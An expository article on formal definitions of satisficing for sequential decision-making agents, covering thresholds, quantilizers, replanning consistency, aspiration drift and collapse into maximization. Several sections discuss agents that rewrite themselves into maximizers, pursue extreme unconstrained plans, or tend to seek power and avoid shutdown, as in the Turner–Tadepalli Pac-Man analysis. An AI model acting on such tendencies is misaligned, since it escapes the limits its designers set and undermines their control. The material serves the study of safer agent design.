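# Formal definitions of satisficing for sequential decision-making agents

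## Satisficing in sequential decisions and three tests of stability

Satisficing means accepting a result that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A maximizing, or optimizing, agent picks whatever gives the highest value of some quantity. The idea of satisficing comes from the economics and psychology of the 1950s, and philosophers still argue about whether it is rational. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the numerical results of its actions, took it up because a good-enough solution can be much quicker to find than an optimal one. Another motive is AI safety, because an agent that maximizes a badly chosen measure often takes extreme or nonsensical actions (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024, *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*).

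For a single choice among options of known value, satisficing means setting a threshold and taking an option that meets it. Satisficing is harder to define for an agent that acts over many steps, because each step changes what is possible afterwards and outcomes depend partly on chance. "Good enough" may refer to the average result, the probability of reaching a target, or a range that the average must stay within. These definitions lead to different behavior, and some are less stable than they look.

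### Simon's rule

The standard starting point is the work of the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticized the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows all his options, assigns a payoff to every outcome and chooses the best option. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a payoff function with only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the aspiration level, a term from psychology. The agent looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and if options appear one at a time, it takes the first that qualifies. A year later Simon used the verb "satisfice" for this behavior.

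His example is the sale of a house whose owner regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. Offers of 16,000 and 25,000 dollars are then both satisfactory, although any sensible owner would prefer 25,000. Simon defended the rule by pointing out that the owner may never face the two offers together, because offers often arrive in sequence and the owner has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. The rule also greatly reduces the work of choosing. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. In two positions that he tried, a search for a clearly won position needed fewer than 100 lines of play.

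The philosopher David Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, described satisficing as a stopping rule. He found it hard to see the point of choosing a lesser option when all the options are already known and ranked, but the idea makes sense when the agent has to search. A satisficer in a cafeteria line stops at the first adequate meal. A careful optimizer may also stop early, but only after judging that the chance of a better meal no longer justifies the effort of looking. The two may choose the same meal, but the satisficer needs only a standard of adequacy, without the optimizer's estimate of what lies further down the line.

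Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, uses the word more narrowly. On his account, a satisficer aims at the good enough purely for its own sake. He distinguishes this from motivated submaximization, in which someone wants as much of a good as possible but gives some of it up to respect another person's rights. Settling for less of one thing as a means to getting the most of another doesn't count as satisficing either. This last case matters for agents that can revise their own standards, because an agent that holds a standard only as a means has reason to drop it when a better means appears.

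### When one choice changes the next

Simon's rule deals with one decision at a time, which he recognized as a limitation because the payoff of a choice may depend on earlier choices. The most direct remedy is to pick a strategy for the whole sequence at the start, but finding the best one would again require more computation than a real organism can manage. He suggested, but did not work out in detail, a compromise in which each choice has two payoffs, the immediate one and the position it leaves the agent in for later choices.

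In an appendix, Simon lets the owner of the house set a new acceptance price every day and asks which prices maximize the expected sale price. Each day's price should equal what the owner can expect to get if the house does not sell that day, so one can find the prices by working backwards from the last day. Suppose the owner must sell by the last day, and each day's offer is 10,000 or 20,000 dollars with equal probability. The last day's offer is worth 15,000 on average, so the acceptance price the day before is 15,000. On that day, the owner would accept 20,000 but turn down 10,000 and wait for an expected 15,000. The average of 20,000 and 15,000 is 17,500, which is the acceptance price one day earlier.

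An owner with this schedule takes the first satisfactory offer, as Simon's rule prescribes, but is still a maximizer. Whether an agent is a satisficer therefore depends on where its aspiration levels come from, not just on having one at each step. Determining this requires a definition that covers the whole course of action.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a number that the agent receives at each step. The transition probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An episode starts in a state $s_0$ and ends when the agent reaches a terminal state. The return $G$ is the sum of the numbers received during the episode.

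In most of reinforcement learning, these numbers are rewards, and more is better by definition. Dima and colleagues drop that assumption and use the term "Total" instead of "return". *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, a post from SatisfIA, a research project on non-maximizing agents, gives the examples of global mean temperature and a client's body mass, neither of which anyone wants to maximize.

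A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ onward if it follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. A Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it:

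$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+V^\pi(s')\bigr]$$

Here $r(s,a,s')$ is the number received in the transition, and the inner sum is $Q^\pi(s,a)$. Terminal states have value 0. Dima and colleagues assume that the model is finite and no state can recur, so one can compute all the values backwards from the end, as Simon's house owner does. A maximizer replaces the average over actions with the highest action value. Using the lowest instead gives the worst that any policy can do in expectation. The range between these extremes is the feasibility interval of the state. For every value in this interval, some policy achieves it in expectation, since the agent can randomize between the two extremes.

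A small game show will serve as the common example. The host tosses a fair coin. If the contestant loses the toss, the game ends with a return of 8. A contestant who wins the toss may take a prize of 9, or pass and get 10. As an MDP this has a start state, a single action there (the toss), and one later state with two actions. A contestant who passes with probability $p$ can expect $9+p$ after a win, so that

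$$V^\pi(s_0)=\tfrac12\cdot 8+\tfrac12\,(9+p)=8.5+\tfrac{p}{2}.$$

The expected return at the start thus runs from 8.5, if the contestant always takes, to 9, if the contestant always passes. After a win, the feasibility interval is 9 to 10. The only decision comes after the only chance event, so a standard that refers to the start of the game may mean something different when the contestant has to act.

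### Five definitions

With this notation the main candidates take one line each.

- Expected return above a threshold: a policy is good enough if $V^\pi(s_0)\ge k$, where $k$ is the threshold.
- Probability of reaching a target: the agent makes $P_\pi(G\ge g)$ as large as possible, or at least as large as some required probability, where $g$ is the target.
- Quantile of the return: the agent makes the smallest $x$ with $P_\pi(G\le x)\ge\tau$ as large as possible, where $\tau$ is a level such as 0.1.
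- Best fraction of a base distribution: the agent draws an action or a policy at random from the top fraction $q$ of a given distribution, ranked by expected return.
- Aspiration interval: a policy is good enough if $V^\pi(s_0)$ lies between a lower limit $e_1$ and an upper limit $e_2$.

Versions of the threshold and target definitions are as old as the idea of satisficing. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953), a draft of the 1955 paper, lists three rules: every possible outcome must reach a level $k$, the expected payoff must reach $k$, or the probability of falling below $k$ must stay within a limit. The published version keeps the first rule and omits the other two, which involve probabilities.

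Later work on learning adopted the expected-return threshold most directly. In *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning*, Michel (2024) looks for a policy whose average reward is above a satisfaction level $S$, and measures an agent's failure by adding up its shortfalls below $S$, with no credit for any excess. Most such work concerns the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and no choice changes the situation for the next one. Ortner writes in a research proposal, *From Satisficing to Optimization in Online Reinforcement Learning*, that there is little work on MDPs in general.

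Two of these definitions use the word "quantile" with different meanings. A quantile of the return describes the distribution of returns under one policy. If the 0.1-quantile is 50, the return is 50 or less with a probability of at least 10 percent, and no lower value has that property. An agent that samples from the best fraction of a base distribution, usually called a quantilizer, compares many options with one another. Given 100 equally likely policies and $q=0.1$, it picks one of the ten with the highest expected returns, regardless of how widely each policy's returns vary, so it may well draw a policy with a very poor 0.1-quantile.

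The definitions also differ in how fully they determine which policy is chosen. A threshold or an interval may admit a great many policies, so a selection rule is needed to choose among them. In Simon's account, this rule is the order in which options come up. A quantilizer has a built-in selection rule, the random draw. The target and quantile definitions require a quantity to be "as large as possible", so they need a selection rule only to break ties.

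### Replanning, self-modification and repeated failure

A definition that picks out sensible behavior at the start of an episode may stop doing so later on. Three tests probe for this.

An agent replans when it reaches a later state and computes its policy again by the same definition. The definition passes this test if it is time-consistent, meaning that replanning never overturns the earlier plan when nothing unforeseen has happened. Maximizing the expected return passes because the best plan at the start is made up of best plans for the states that may follow. Satisficing definitions are not guaranteed to pass, because a condition on $V^\pi(s_0)$ concerns an average over all possible outcomes, and some of those outcomes have been ruled out by the time the agent replans.

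The same definition can fail the replanning test if the agent has no memory but pass if it does. Suppose an agent needs a return of 10 and receives 3 in its first step. If it applies its definition afresh, it requires another 10. It requires only 7 if it works with an augmented state, which combines the state of the world with a remembered quantity such as the return still needed.

The self-modification test lets the agent rewrite its own decision rule or build a successor to act for the rest of the episode. The agent might use this to install a maximizer. A definition passes weakly if it gives the agent no reason to do so, and strongly if it gives the agent a reason not to. The strong pass requires more because an indifferent agent's choice depends on its selection rule. In the game show, a contestant could change their rule before the toss, when they can foresee what their present rule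 will make them do after a win.

An agent may fail repeatedly because of bad luck or because no policy can meet its standard, and it may find the two hard to tell apart. A contestant who always passes has an expected return of 9 but still goes home with 8 half the time. One such contestant in 32 will lose five times in a row, which is not evidence that the policy was wrong. The SatisfIA post proves that an agent with a correct model can make its expected return equal a given value if and only if that value lies in the starting state's feasibility interval. In the second case, the value lies outside the interval and the definition does not cover it, so the designer has to add a rule for what the agent does next.

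Existing algorithms fill this gap in different ways. Under the "policy satisficing" rule in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018), the agent chooses at random while every option's average is below the aspiration level. Michel's general algorithm falls back on a standard method for finding the best option, so an agent that cannot reach its aspiration level becomes an ordinary optimizer. Simon let the aspiration level fall until an option met it. A definition passes the test if the agent, after falling short many times, still seeks what was good enough by its original goal.

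### Collapse and drift

An agent can fail these tests in two ways. One is collapse into maximization, in which an agent defined as satisficing acts to maximize some quantity. That quantity may be the expected return, a probability, or the speed with which the agent reaches its goal.

Satisficing can collapse into maximizing even without self-modification. One cause is the aspiration level itself. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (2021) deliberately sets it so high that only the best action satisfies the agent, which keeps exploring until it finds that action. Another cause is the selection rule. In the policy satisficing rule, once any option's average exceeds the aspiration level, the agent takes the option with the highest average. Ortner acknowledges that his satisficing algorithm for MDPs similarly computes and carries out the optimal policy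 of its estimated model whenever it exploits what it has learned. This is a reasonable shortcut for learning quickly, but it does not help avoid extreme behavior, because the threshold then affects only how long the agent explores. Revising the aspiration level can also lead to maximizing. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler describe an adjustment rule that leads a bandit player to maximize expected utility in the long run.

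Drift is a change in what the agent counts as good enough that its original goal does not justify. The qualification is needed because a sound plan often requires the aspiration to change. Let $e(s')$ be the expected return that the agent aims for from state $s'$ onward, and $e(s,a)$ what it aimed for when it chose action $a$ in state $s$. The change is part of the plan if

$$e(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+e(s')\bigr],$$

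so that the later aspirations, weighted by their probabilities and added to what the agent receives on the way, average out to the earlier one.

The SatisfIA post gives the example of a household robot that shops for apples and aims to bring home 2.5 on average. It takes public transport, which gets it to the market in time with probability 2/3, and there it can buy either three apples or six. Its aspiration rises to 3.75 if it arrives in time and falls to 0 if it arrives too late. These changes are not drift, because the average across both outcomes is still 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. If the robot instead settled for three apples after reaching the market, it would bring home only 2 on average, and nothing in its instructions would justify the shortfall.

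Aspirations may also change from one episode to the next for good reason. The household in the example eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve, so with $x$ apples in stock it asks for $21+(5-x)$. The order varies from week to week, but the underlying standard of 26 apples after each trip stays the same.

New information can also justify changing the standard. Schmidtz imagines a buyer who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes, concludes that the original standard was based on too pessimistic a view of the market, and resumes the search with a higher standard. He finds it harder to explain why people should come to regard their whole situation as unsatisfactory merely because they can now attain more. It seems rational to him to aim higher when higher goals become attainable, but he cannot say why the standard for being satisfied should rise too.

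## Requiring an expected return above a threshold

A threshold $k$ for the expected return picks out a set of acceptable policies:

$$\Pi_k=\{\pi : V^\pi(s_0)\ge k\}.$$

In the game show, a contestant who passes with probability $p$ after a win has an expected return of $8.5+p/2$. Every policy is acceptable if $k$ is 8.5 or less. If $k=8.8$, the contestant has to pass with a probability of at least 0.6 after a win. If $k=9$, the contestant has to pass every time after a win, and if $k$ is higher, no policy is acceptable.

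The definition sets a minimum expected return but no maximum, so if any policy qualifies, the one with the highest expected return does too. The definition therefore never rules out maximization, and it can require it. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), for example, the optimal satisfaction level for a bandit lies halfway between the true averages of the best and second-best options, so only the best option meets it.

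Lower thresholds leave many acceptable policies, and the definition does not determine which of them the agent will follow.

### Undefined behavior

Armstrong (2015), in *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, illustrated the problem with an agent that needs an expected utility (here, the return) of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent might press the button and do nothing else. It would also meet the threshold if it first wrote a giant work of Harry Potter fan fiction, turned itself into a maximizer of some unrelated quantity, or sent out a machine to convert the universe into cream cheese, provided that it still pressed the button. The definition doesn't require a satisficer to do only the minimum necessary, although people tend to picture it that way, so a designer who wants restraint has to add that requirement.

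Commenters on an earlier post, Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), had raised the same difficulty. One objected that a maximizer may also face a tie. Another replied that a maximizer rarely finds strategies exactly tied in the real world, whereas a satisficer faces ties much more often. The selection rule therefore determines most of what a satisficer does.

### Four selection rules

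Suppose a program that runs errands for an office has to obtain at least 10 paperclips in expectation, and it knows four plans:

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Minutes | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a colleague | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Bend wire by hand | 10 | 120 | 1 |
| Order a box | 100 | 3 | 5 |
| Divert a factory's deliveries | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0 |

Asking a colleague falls short of the threshold, and the other three plans are acceptable.

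The simplest selection rule is Simon's, under which the program takes the first acceptable plan it finds, so its behavior depends on the order of its search. A program that starts with what office workers usually do will probably order a box, while one that starts with the fastest plans will divert the deliveries.

Another rule is to choose each acceptable plan with equal probability. In the example, the program then leaves the factory alone with probability 2/3. But this probability depends on how finely the program distinguishes its plans. If the acceptable plans include 98 ways to divert the deliveries, it falls to 2/100. A quantilizer addresses this by weighting the plans with a base distribution.

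The program could also take the acceptable plan that scores lowest on some measure of resources used or side effects. This rule comes closest to the idea of doing the minimum necessary, but it makes the program a maximizer, since minimizing a quantity is the same as maximizing its negative. The plan it takes depends on the measure. If the measure counts only minutes or dollars, the program diverts the deliveries. It bends wire by hand only if the measure includes the effects on other people. The same problem arose when a commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* described a satisficer as an agent that maximizes until it meets some criterion and then stops, and added that one usually wants satisfaction quickly. The reply was that such an agent maximizes the inverse of the time it needs.

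A more general rule is to meet the threshold and then maximize something else. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study this approach for agents with several objectives. The user ranks the objectives by importance and sets a threshold for each one except the last. The method treats all values above a threshold as equal, and a less important objective matters only when the more important ones are tied. With two objectives, the agent compares policies by $\min(V_1^\pi,k)$ and uses $V_2^\pi$ to break ties. If some policies reach $k$, the agent picks the one among them with the highest $V_2$. If none does, it maximizes $V_1$. The agent maximizes one of the objectives in both cases, although this may be exactly what the designer wants if the second objective is well chosen.

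Some versions of the method replace the threshold with a slack, which is a permitted distance from the optimum. Tercan and Prabhu contrast a threshold, such as arriving within 30 minutes, with a slack, such as being at most 20 percent slower than the fastest possible trip. With a slack, the agent must find out what the optimum is, and the standard becomes stricter whenever a faster route opens, while the 30-minute threshold stays the same.

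### Capping the expectation or the outcome

A threshold on the expected return does not limit how widely the return varies. Armstrong's 2011 post describes an agent with a threshold of 9 paperclips that is content once it is 90 percent sure of having made 10. A commenter gave a more extreme example, a gamble that yields 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips with a probability of 10<sup>−100</sup> and otherwise none. The expected number is 10, so the gamble meets the threshold, although it will almost certainly produce nothing.

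The commenter contrasted two formulas that are easy to confuse. If $U$ is the number of paperclips, an agent may try to maximize either

$$\min(E[U],\,9)\qquad\text{or}\qquad E[\min(U,\,9)].$$

The formula on the left caps the expectation, so the gamble scores $\min(10,9)=9$, the same as nine paperclips for certain. The formula on the right caps each outcome before averaging, so paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing to the score. The gamble scores $9\times10^{-100}$, and the agent chooses nine certain paperclips instead.

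Capping the outcome removes the attraction of tiny chances of enormous returns, but it does not produce a satisficer under this definition. An agent that maximizes $E[\min(U,9)]$ still maximizes expected utility, with a utility function that is bounded above. Armstrong's post makes this point and adds that such an agent may obsessively count the paperclips it already has. If it has either nine paperclips or none, increasing its confidence that it has nine from 99.9 to 99.99 percent raises its expected capped utility from 8.991 to 8.9991. It always gains something by checking again, whereas an agent with a capped expectation can stop as soon as the expectation reaches 9.

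A different weakness of the capped expectation is that it is not the expected value of any utility function. If two options are equally good for an expected utility maximizer, they remain equally good when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Decision theorists call this principle independence, and the capped expectation violates it. With a threshold of 9, a certain 9 and a certain 10 both score 9. But a fair coin toss between 9 and 8 has an expectation of 8.5, while one between 10 and 8 has an expectation of 9, so only the second reaches the threshold. These tosses are the two pure strategies in the game show.

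### The failure under replanning

The game show comes from another comment on Armstrong's post, in which the contestant is a satisficer named Sally with a threshold of 9. Before the toss, the only acceptable policy is to pass after a win. Suppose Sally plans to do this and wins. If she then applies her definition again, counting only the expected return from that point on, both options are acceptable, because passing brings 10 and taking brings 9. If she follows Simon's rule, she takes the 9 because it is the first acceptable offer.

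A contestant who behaves this way has an expected return of only 8.5 at the start. If Sally chooses at random between the two acceptable actions, her expected return is 8.75, which is still below the threshold. The definition therefore fails the replanning test even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Sally can also foresee this failure, which would give her a reason to rewrite herself as a maximizer before the toss.

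Osogami and Morimura (2021), in *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*, regard time consistency as a minimal requirement for rational decisions. They show that an agent that takes the "optimal" actions of a time-inconsistent problem can be guaranteed to do worse than one that takes "suboptimal" actions. The game show is a milder case, because for the same toss, a contestant who takes the 9 never gets more than one who passes, and gets less after every win.

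The same failure occurs in constrained MDPs, where an agent maximizes one quantity while keeping the expected value of another within a limit. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the only optimal policy may then violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the principle that an optimal plan remains optimal at every state it leads to. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, retell his example, which has the same structure as the game show. With probability 1/2, the process enters a region where it spends 20 percent of its time in bad states. Otherwise, it reaches a state where the agent chooses between two actions. Action $b$ earns 20 dollars per step and leads to bad states 10 percent of the time. Action $a$ earns 10 dollars per step and leads to fewer bad states. The expected share of time in bad states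 must not exceed 12.5 percent. At the start, a plan to take $b$ is not allowed because its expected share is 15 percent, the average of 20 and 10 percent. But if the agent solves the problem again when it reaches the choice, it takes $b$, because 10 percent is below the limit.

Similar trouble arises when a learning algorithm applies the threshold separately at every step. Tercan and Prabhu examine a thresholded version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that uses a Bellman equation to learn action values from experience. This equation does not hold for thresholded objectives, so Q-learning loses its usual guarantee of convergence. In one of their mazes, the primary objective is to reach a goal, which is the only source of reward for that objective, and the secondary objective is to avoid bad tiles. If later rewards count in full, every action has a value equal to the threshold, because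 the agent can still reach the goal afterwards. The agent may then put off reaching the goal forever, even though each of its steps is acceptable. If later rewards count for less, only actions that lead directly to the goal meet the threshold. Everywhere else, the agent pursues only the goal and ignores the bad tiles.

Their own method avoids this by judging a whole policy by its expected return from the initial state. It adjusts the policy until the most important objective reaches its threshold, then improves the next objective through changes that should not harm the first. The results are promising but uneven. On a task of the kind where thresholded Q-learning fails to reach the goal, four of ten training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90 percent of episodes. In another maze, where avoiding bad tiles was the most important objective, seven of ten did.

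### Subtracting what the agent has received

Thresholded Q-learning performs poorly when there are intermediate rewards, because it cannot account for those the agent has already received. Subtracting these rewards from the threshold, as in the earlier example of an augmented state, corrects this mistake.

But the subtraction does not help Sally. She has received nothing when she has to choose, so she still needs 9 and can still take the 9. Paying her earlier would not change this. Suppose the show gives every contestant 5 for turning up and reduces all the prizes by 5. After a win, Sally subtracts the 5 from her threshold and needs another 4. The offers are now 4 and 5, so taking the 4 is still acceptable.

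This happens because an expected return depends on every possible outcome, including those that do not occur. At the start, Sally had to allow for a loss, which would leave her 1 short of the threshold, and only a return of 10 after a win could make up for that. Once she has won, her calculation no longer includes the possible loss, and what she has received so far contains no information about it.

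Subtraction is enough when nothing is random. It is also enough when the actual return must meet the requirement in every possible outcome, because the returns in other outcomes then don't affect whether this one meets it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method for this second case called Sauté RL, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state so that the agent stays within its limit with probability one.

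### Thresholds for the next states

A requirement on the expected return needs a separate threshold for each state that may follow. Suppose the agent is in state $s$ with threshold $k(s)$. It chooses an action $a$ and, at the same time, commits itself to a threshold $k(s')$ for every possible next state, subject to the condition

$$\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+k(s')\bigr]\;\ge\;k(s).$$

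This is the averaging condition that separates a planned change of aspiration from drift, but with an inequality instead of an equality. If the agent achieves an expected return of at least $k(s')$ from each next state, its expected return from $s$ is at least the left-hand side, and therefore at least $k(s)$. No reward follows a terminal state, so the threshold there must not exceed 0. Backward induction from the terminal states then shows that the agent meets its original threshold at the start.

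The agent must also be able to meet the new thresholds, so $k(s')$ must not exceed $V^{\max}(s')$, the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state $s'$. If the current threshold is attainable, suitable new ones always exist, because the agent can take the best action and set every $k(s')$ equal to $V^{\max}(s')$. An agent with a correct model and an attainable threshold can therefore always find a suitable action and new thresholds at each later step. The condition does not exclude any acceptable policy, since the policy's expected returns in later states can serve as the thresholds.

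*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) uses the same inequality and calls the thresholds value demands. The agent uses an augmented state $(s,v)$, where $v$ is the expected return it must still achieve. Related methods track a limit on future costs. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), the policy chooses the next budget together with the action. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), the budget may also depend on the next state, and the method excludes state-budget pairs that leave no permissible action. The algorithm in *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* similarly carries aspirations forward, but keeps the equality.

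In the game show, a threshold of 9 at the start requires the thresholds after a loss and after a win to average at least 9. The highest returns available in these two cases are 8 and 10, so the thresholds must be exactly 8 and 10, and Sally now has to pass after a win. With a threshold of 8.8 at the start and 8 after a loss, she needs an expected return of at least 9.6 after a win, so she has to pass with a probability of at least 0.6, the same range that the original definition allowed. If she replans with the remembered threshold, she may switch from one acceptable policy to another, depending on her selection rule, but her expected return at the start cannot fall below 8.8.

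The condition often leaves some freedom in setting the thresholds, so setting them is part of the selection rule. Suppose a contestant who loses can also choose, between 6 and 8, and the threshold at the start is 8. Thresholds of 6 after a loss and 10 after a win average 8, as do thresholds of 8 and 8. With 6 and 10, the contestant may settle for 6 after a loss but must pass after a win. With 8 and 8, they must choose the 8 after a loss but may take either prize after a win.

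McMahan's agent looks for the lowest-cost policy that meets the value demand. This can be as hard as the knapsack problem, in one version of which the task is to find the lowest-cost collection of items that reaches a required total value. Here the items are the possible next states, and demanding a high return in one of them contributes to the required average but adds cost. Even with only two possible demands for each state, the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case exactly. McMahan's algorithm finds approximate solutions by settling the demands one state at a time and rounding them. The problem is hard because he allows only deterministic policies, arguing that a self-driving car, for example, should not change lanes at random. If the agent may randomize, efficient methods exist for constraints on expected values.

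### Should luck change the standard?

The remembered thresholds restore consistency, but they make an agent's permitted choices depend on more than its current options. A contestant who starts the game just after a win may take the 9, while Sally, who faces the same two offers, has to refuse it because of a loss that did not happen.

Chong and colleagues prove a corresponding result for constrained MDPs. Under suitable conditions, the optimal policy remains optimal at later states if one adjusts the limit there. In Haviv's example, the limit on bad states falls from 12.5 to 5 percent in the state where the agent has to choose, because the other branch has used up the rest. Chong and colleagues suspect this would not satisfy Haviv, who thinks the agent should take action $b$ in that state. One could argue that a constraint should not depend on what happened earlier.

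They add an example in which the adjustment seems plainly unreasonable. Someone wants to keep the expected risk of going broke below a limit and has a very small chance of winning the lottery. Because a win is so unlikely, what happens after it hardly affects the average. If the chance is less than 1 in 11, the optimal policy is to squander the money after a win.

Thresholds on the expected return behave in the same way. Suppose the threshold is 9 and an unlikely event has probability 0.01. If the agent can expect 10 when the event does not occur, the threshold after the event can be as low as −90, since $0.99\times10+0.01\times(-90)=9$. If the agent can expect only 8 when the event does not occur, the threshold after the event must be at least 108. The agent may therefore accept extremely low expected returns after some rare events and require extremely high ones after others. A designer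 can prevent the first problem by keeping the threshold at 9 whether or not the event occurs, since the overall expected return is allowed to exceed 9. The second is harder to avoid because the overall expected return would otherwise fall below 9.

Haviv proposes imposing the constraint on every possible course of events instead of on the average. No policy can satisfy such a constraint in his own example, because half the time the process enters the region with too many bad states whatever the agent does. Sally would have the same problem, since she cannot get 9 after a loss. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only the consequences that the agent's decision can influence. For Sally, this would mean a threshold of 9 after a win and none after a loss. She could then take the 9 without inconsistency, but she would have given up the original requirement of an expected 9 at the start.

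The right choice depends on the purpose of the threshold. A household that needs a certain number of apples on average has good reason to let a large purchase on one trip make up for an empty basket on another. If the threshold is the minimum acceptable on each occasion, as in the treatment of a patient, it is hard to see why it should rise because of bad luck that the patient could have had but didn't. A threshold on $V^\pi(s_0)$ expresses the first aim, and an agent that pursues it consistently has to accept the adjustments.

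### Near the feasible maximum

An agent that replans consistently must maximize if its threshold equals the highest feasible expected return. Suppose $k(s)=V^{\max}(s)$. The thresholds for the next states cannot exceed $V^{\max}(s')$, so for any action $a$

$$\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+k(s')\bigr]\;\le\;\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+V^{\max}(s')\bigr]\;\le\;V^{\max}(s).$$

The averaging condition requires the left-hand side to be at least $V^{\max}(s)$, so all three expressions must be equal. The action must therefore be optimal, and $k(s')$ must equal $V^{\max}(s')$ in every state that can follow. The same argument applies in each later state until the episode ends.

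The game show with a threshold of 9 is a case of this kind, because 9 is also the highest expected return at the start. After reading the comment about Sally, Armstrong added to his post that satisficers who choose a whole strategy in advance would behave as maximizers in many situations. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that such an agent still differs from a maximizer when several strategies lie above the threshold, because it can use its original tie-breaking rule to choose among them. Both are right, but about different thresholds. Sally must choose the strategy with the highest expected return if the threshold is 9, but lowering it to 8.8 allows her to take the smaller prize up to 40 percent of the time.

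One can calculate how closely a satisficer has to resemble a maximizer. Let $\rho(s)$ be the probability that the agent reaches state $s$ under its policy. Any loss in that state, compared with the best possible continuation, reduces the expected return at the start by the loss times $\rho(s)$. The total reduction must not exceed the distance between the threshold and the feasible maximum, so that

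$$V^{\max}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\;\le\;\frac{V^{\max}(s_0)-k}{\rho(s)}.$$

With a threshold of 8.8, Sally's expected return at the start can fall 0.2 short of the maximum. She wins half the time, so it may fall 0.4 short after a win, which again gives 9.6. An agent with a threshold just below the maximum must therefore act almost like a maximizer in the states it usually visits, and has real freedom only in rare ones. A designer who does not know the feasible maximum may set such a threshold by accident.

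### Retargetability and power

Setting the threshold well below the maximum does not by itself make the agent's behavior harmless. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, study a satisficer that chooses uniformly at random among all options whose expected utility reaches a threshold. They conclude that this agent tends to seek power, in the sense of keeping its options open and staying alive.

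Their main example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. Pac-Man can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible assignments. With a threshold of 3, two endings are always acceptable. In the two assignments that give death a utility of 0, Pac-Man is certain to survive. In the other four, death is one of the two acceptable endings and has a probability of 1/2, so death is never more likely than survival.

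Averaged over the six assignments, the probability of survival is 2/3 whatever the threshold, because two of the three endings require survival. With a threshold of 7, only the ending worth 10 is acceptable, so the satisficer acts as a maximizer and survives in four of the six assignments. With a threshold of 0, all three endings are acceptable, and Pac-Man survives with probability 2/3 in each assignment.

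Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its parameters, such as the utilities, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Let $A$ be a set of options that do not require power and $B$ a set of options that do. Suppose $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, meaning roughly that swapping the labels of outcomes can turn $A$ into $n$ different parts of $B$, and suppose these swaps leave the set of all available options unchanged. They prove that, for any utility function, at least $n$ times as many ways of reassigning its values to the outcomes make the agent more likely to choose from $B$ than from $A$ as do the opposite. The result holds for every procedure that depends only on the options' expected utilities, including maximizers, minimizers and the random satisficer.

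The result applies to an actual agent only if its options have the required symmetry and it can choose among final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a randomly chosen destination, and the result concerns agents that can do the latter. They also state that their results do not prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world, and give no cause for concern if the AI shares human interests or its decisions are not retargetable. In *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, a forum post about the paper, Turner lists satisficers among the agents covered, but adds "as I formalized them".

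In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) questions the step from counting utility functions to predicting behavior. He addresses an earlier theorem by Turner and others about optimal agents, but expects many of his remarks to apply to its extensions. He gives the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values produces a robber, but this does not mean the person could easily have become one. Likewise, training does not draw an AI's goals at random from all possible reassignments of values.

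Thorstad also imagines replacing the single state in which an agent is shut down with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most utility functions favor going there, so designers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see through this trick because the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting states was not a good guide to its behavior in the first place. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it does not undermine the more modest conclusion that a lower threshold, combined with a random choice, provides no protection of its own.

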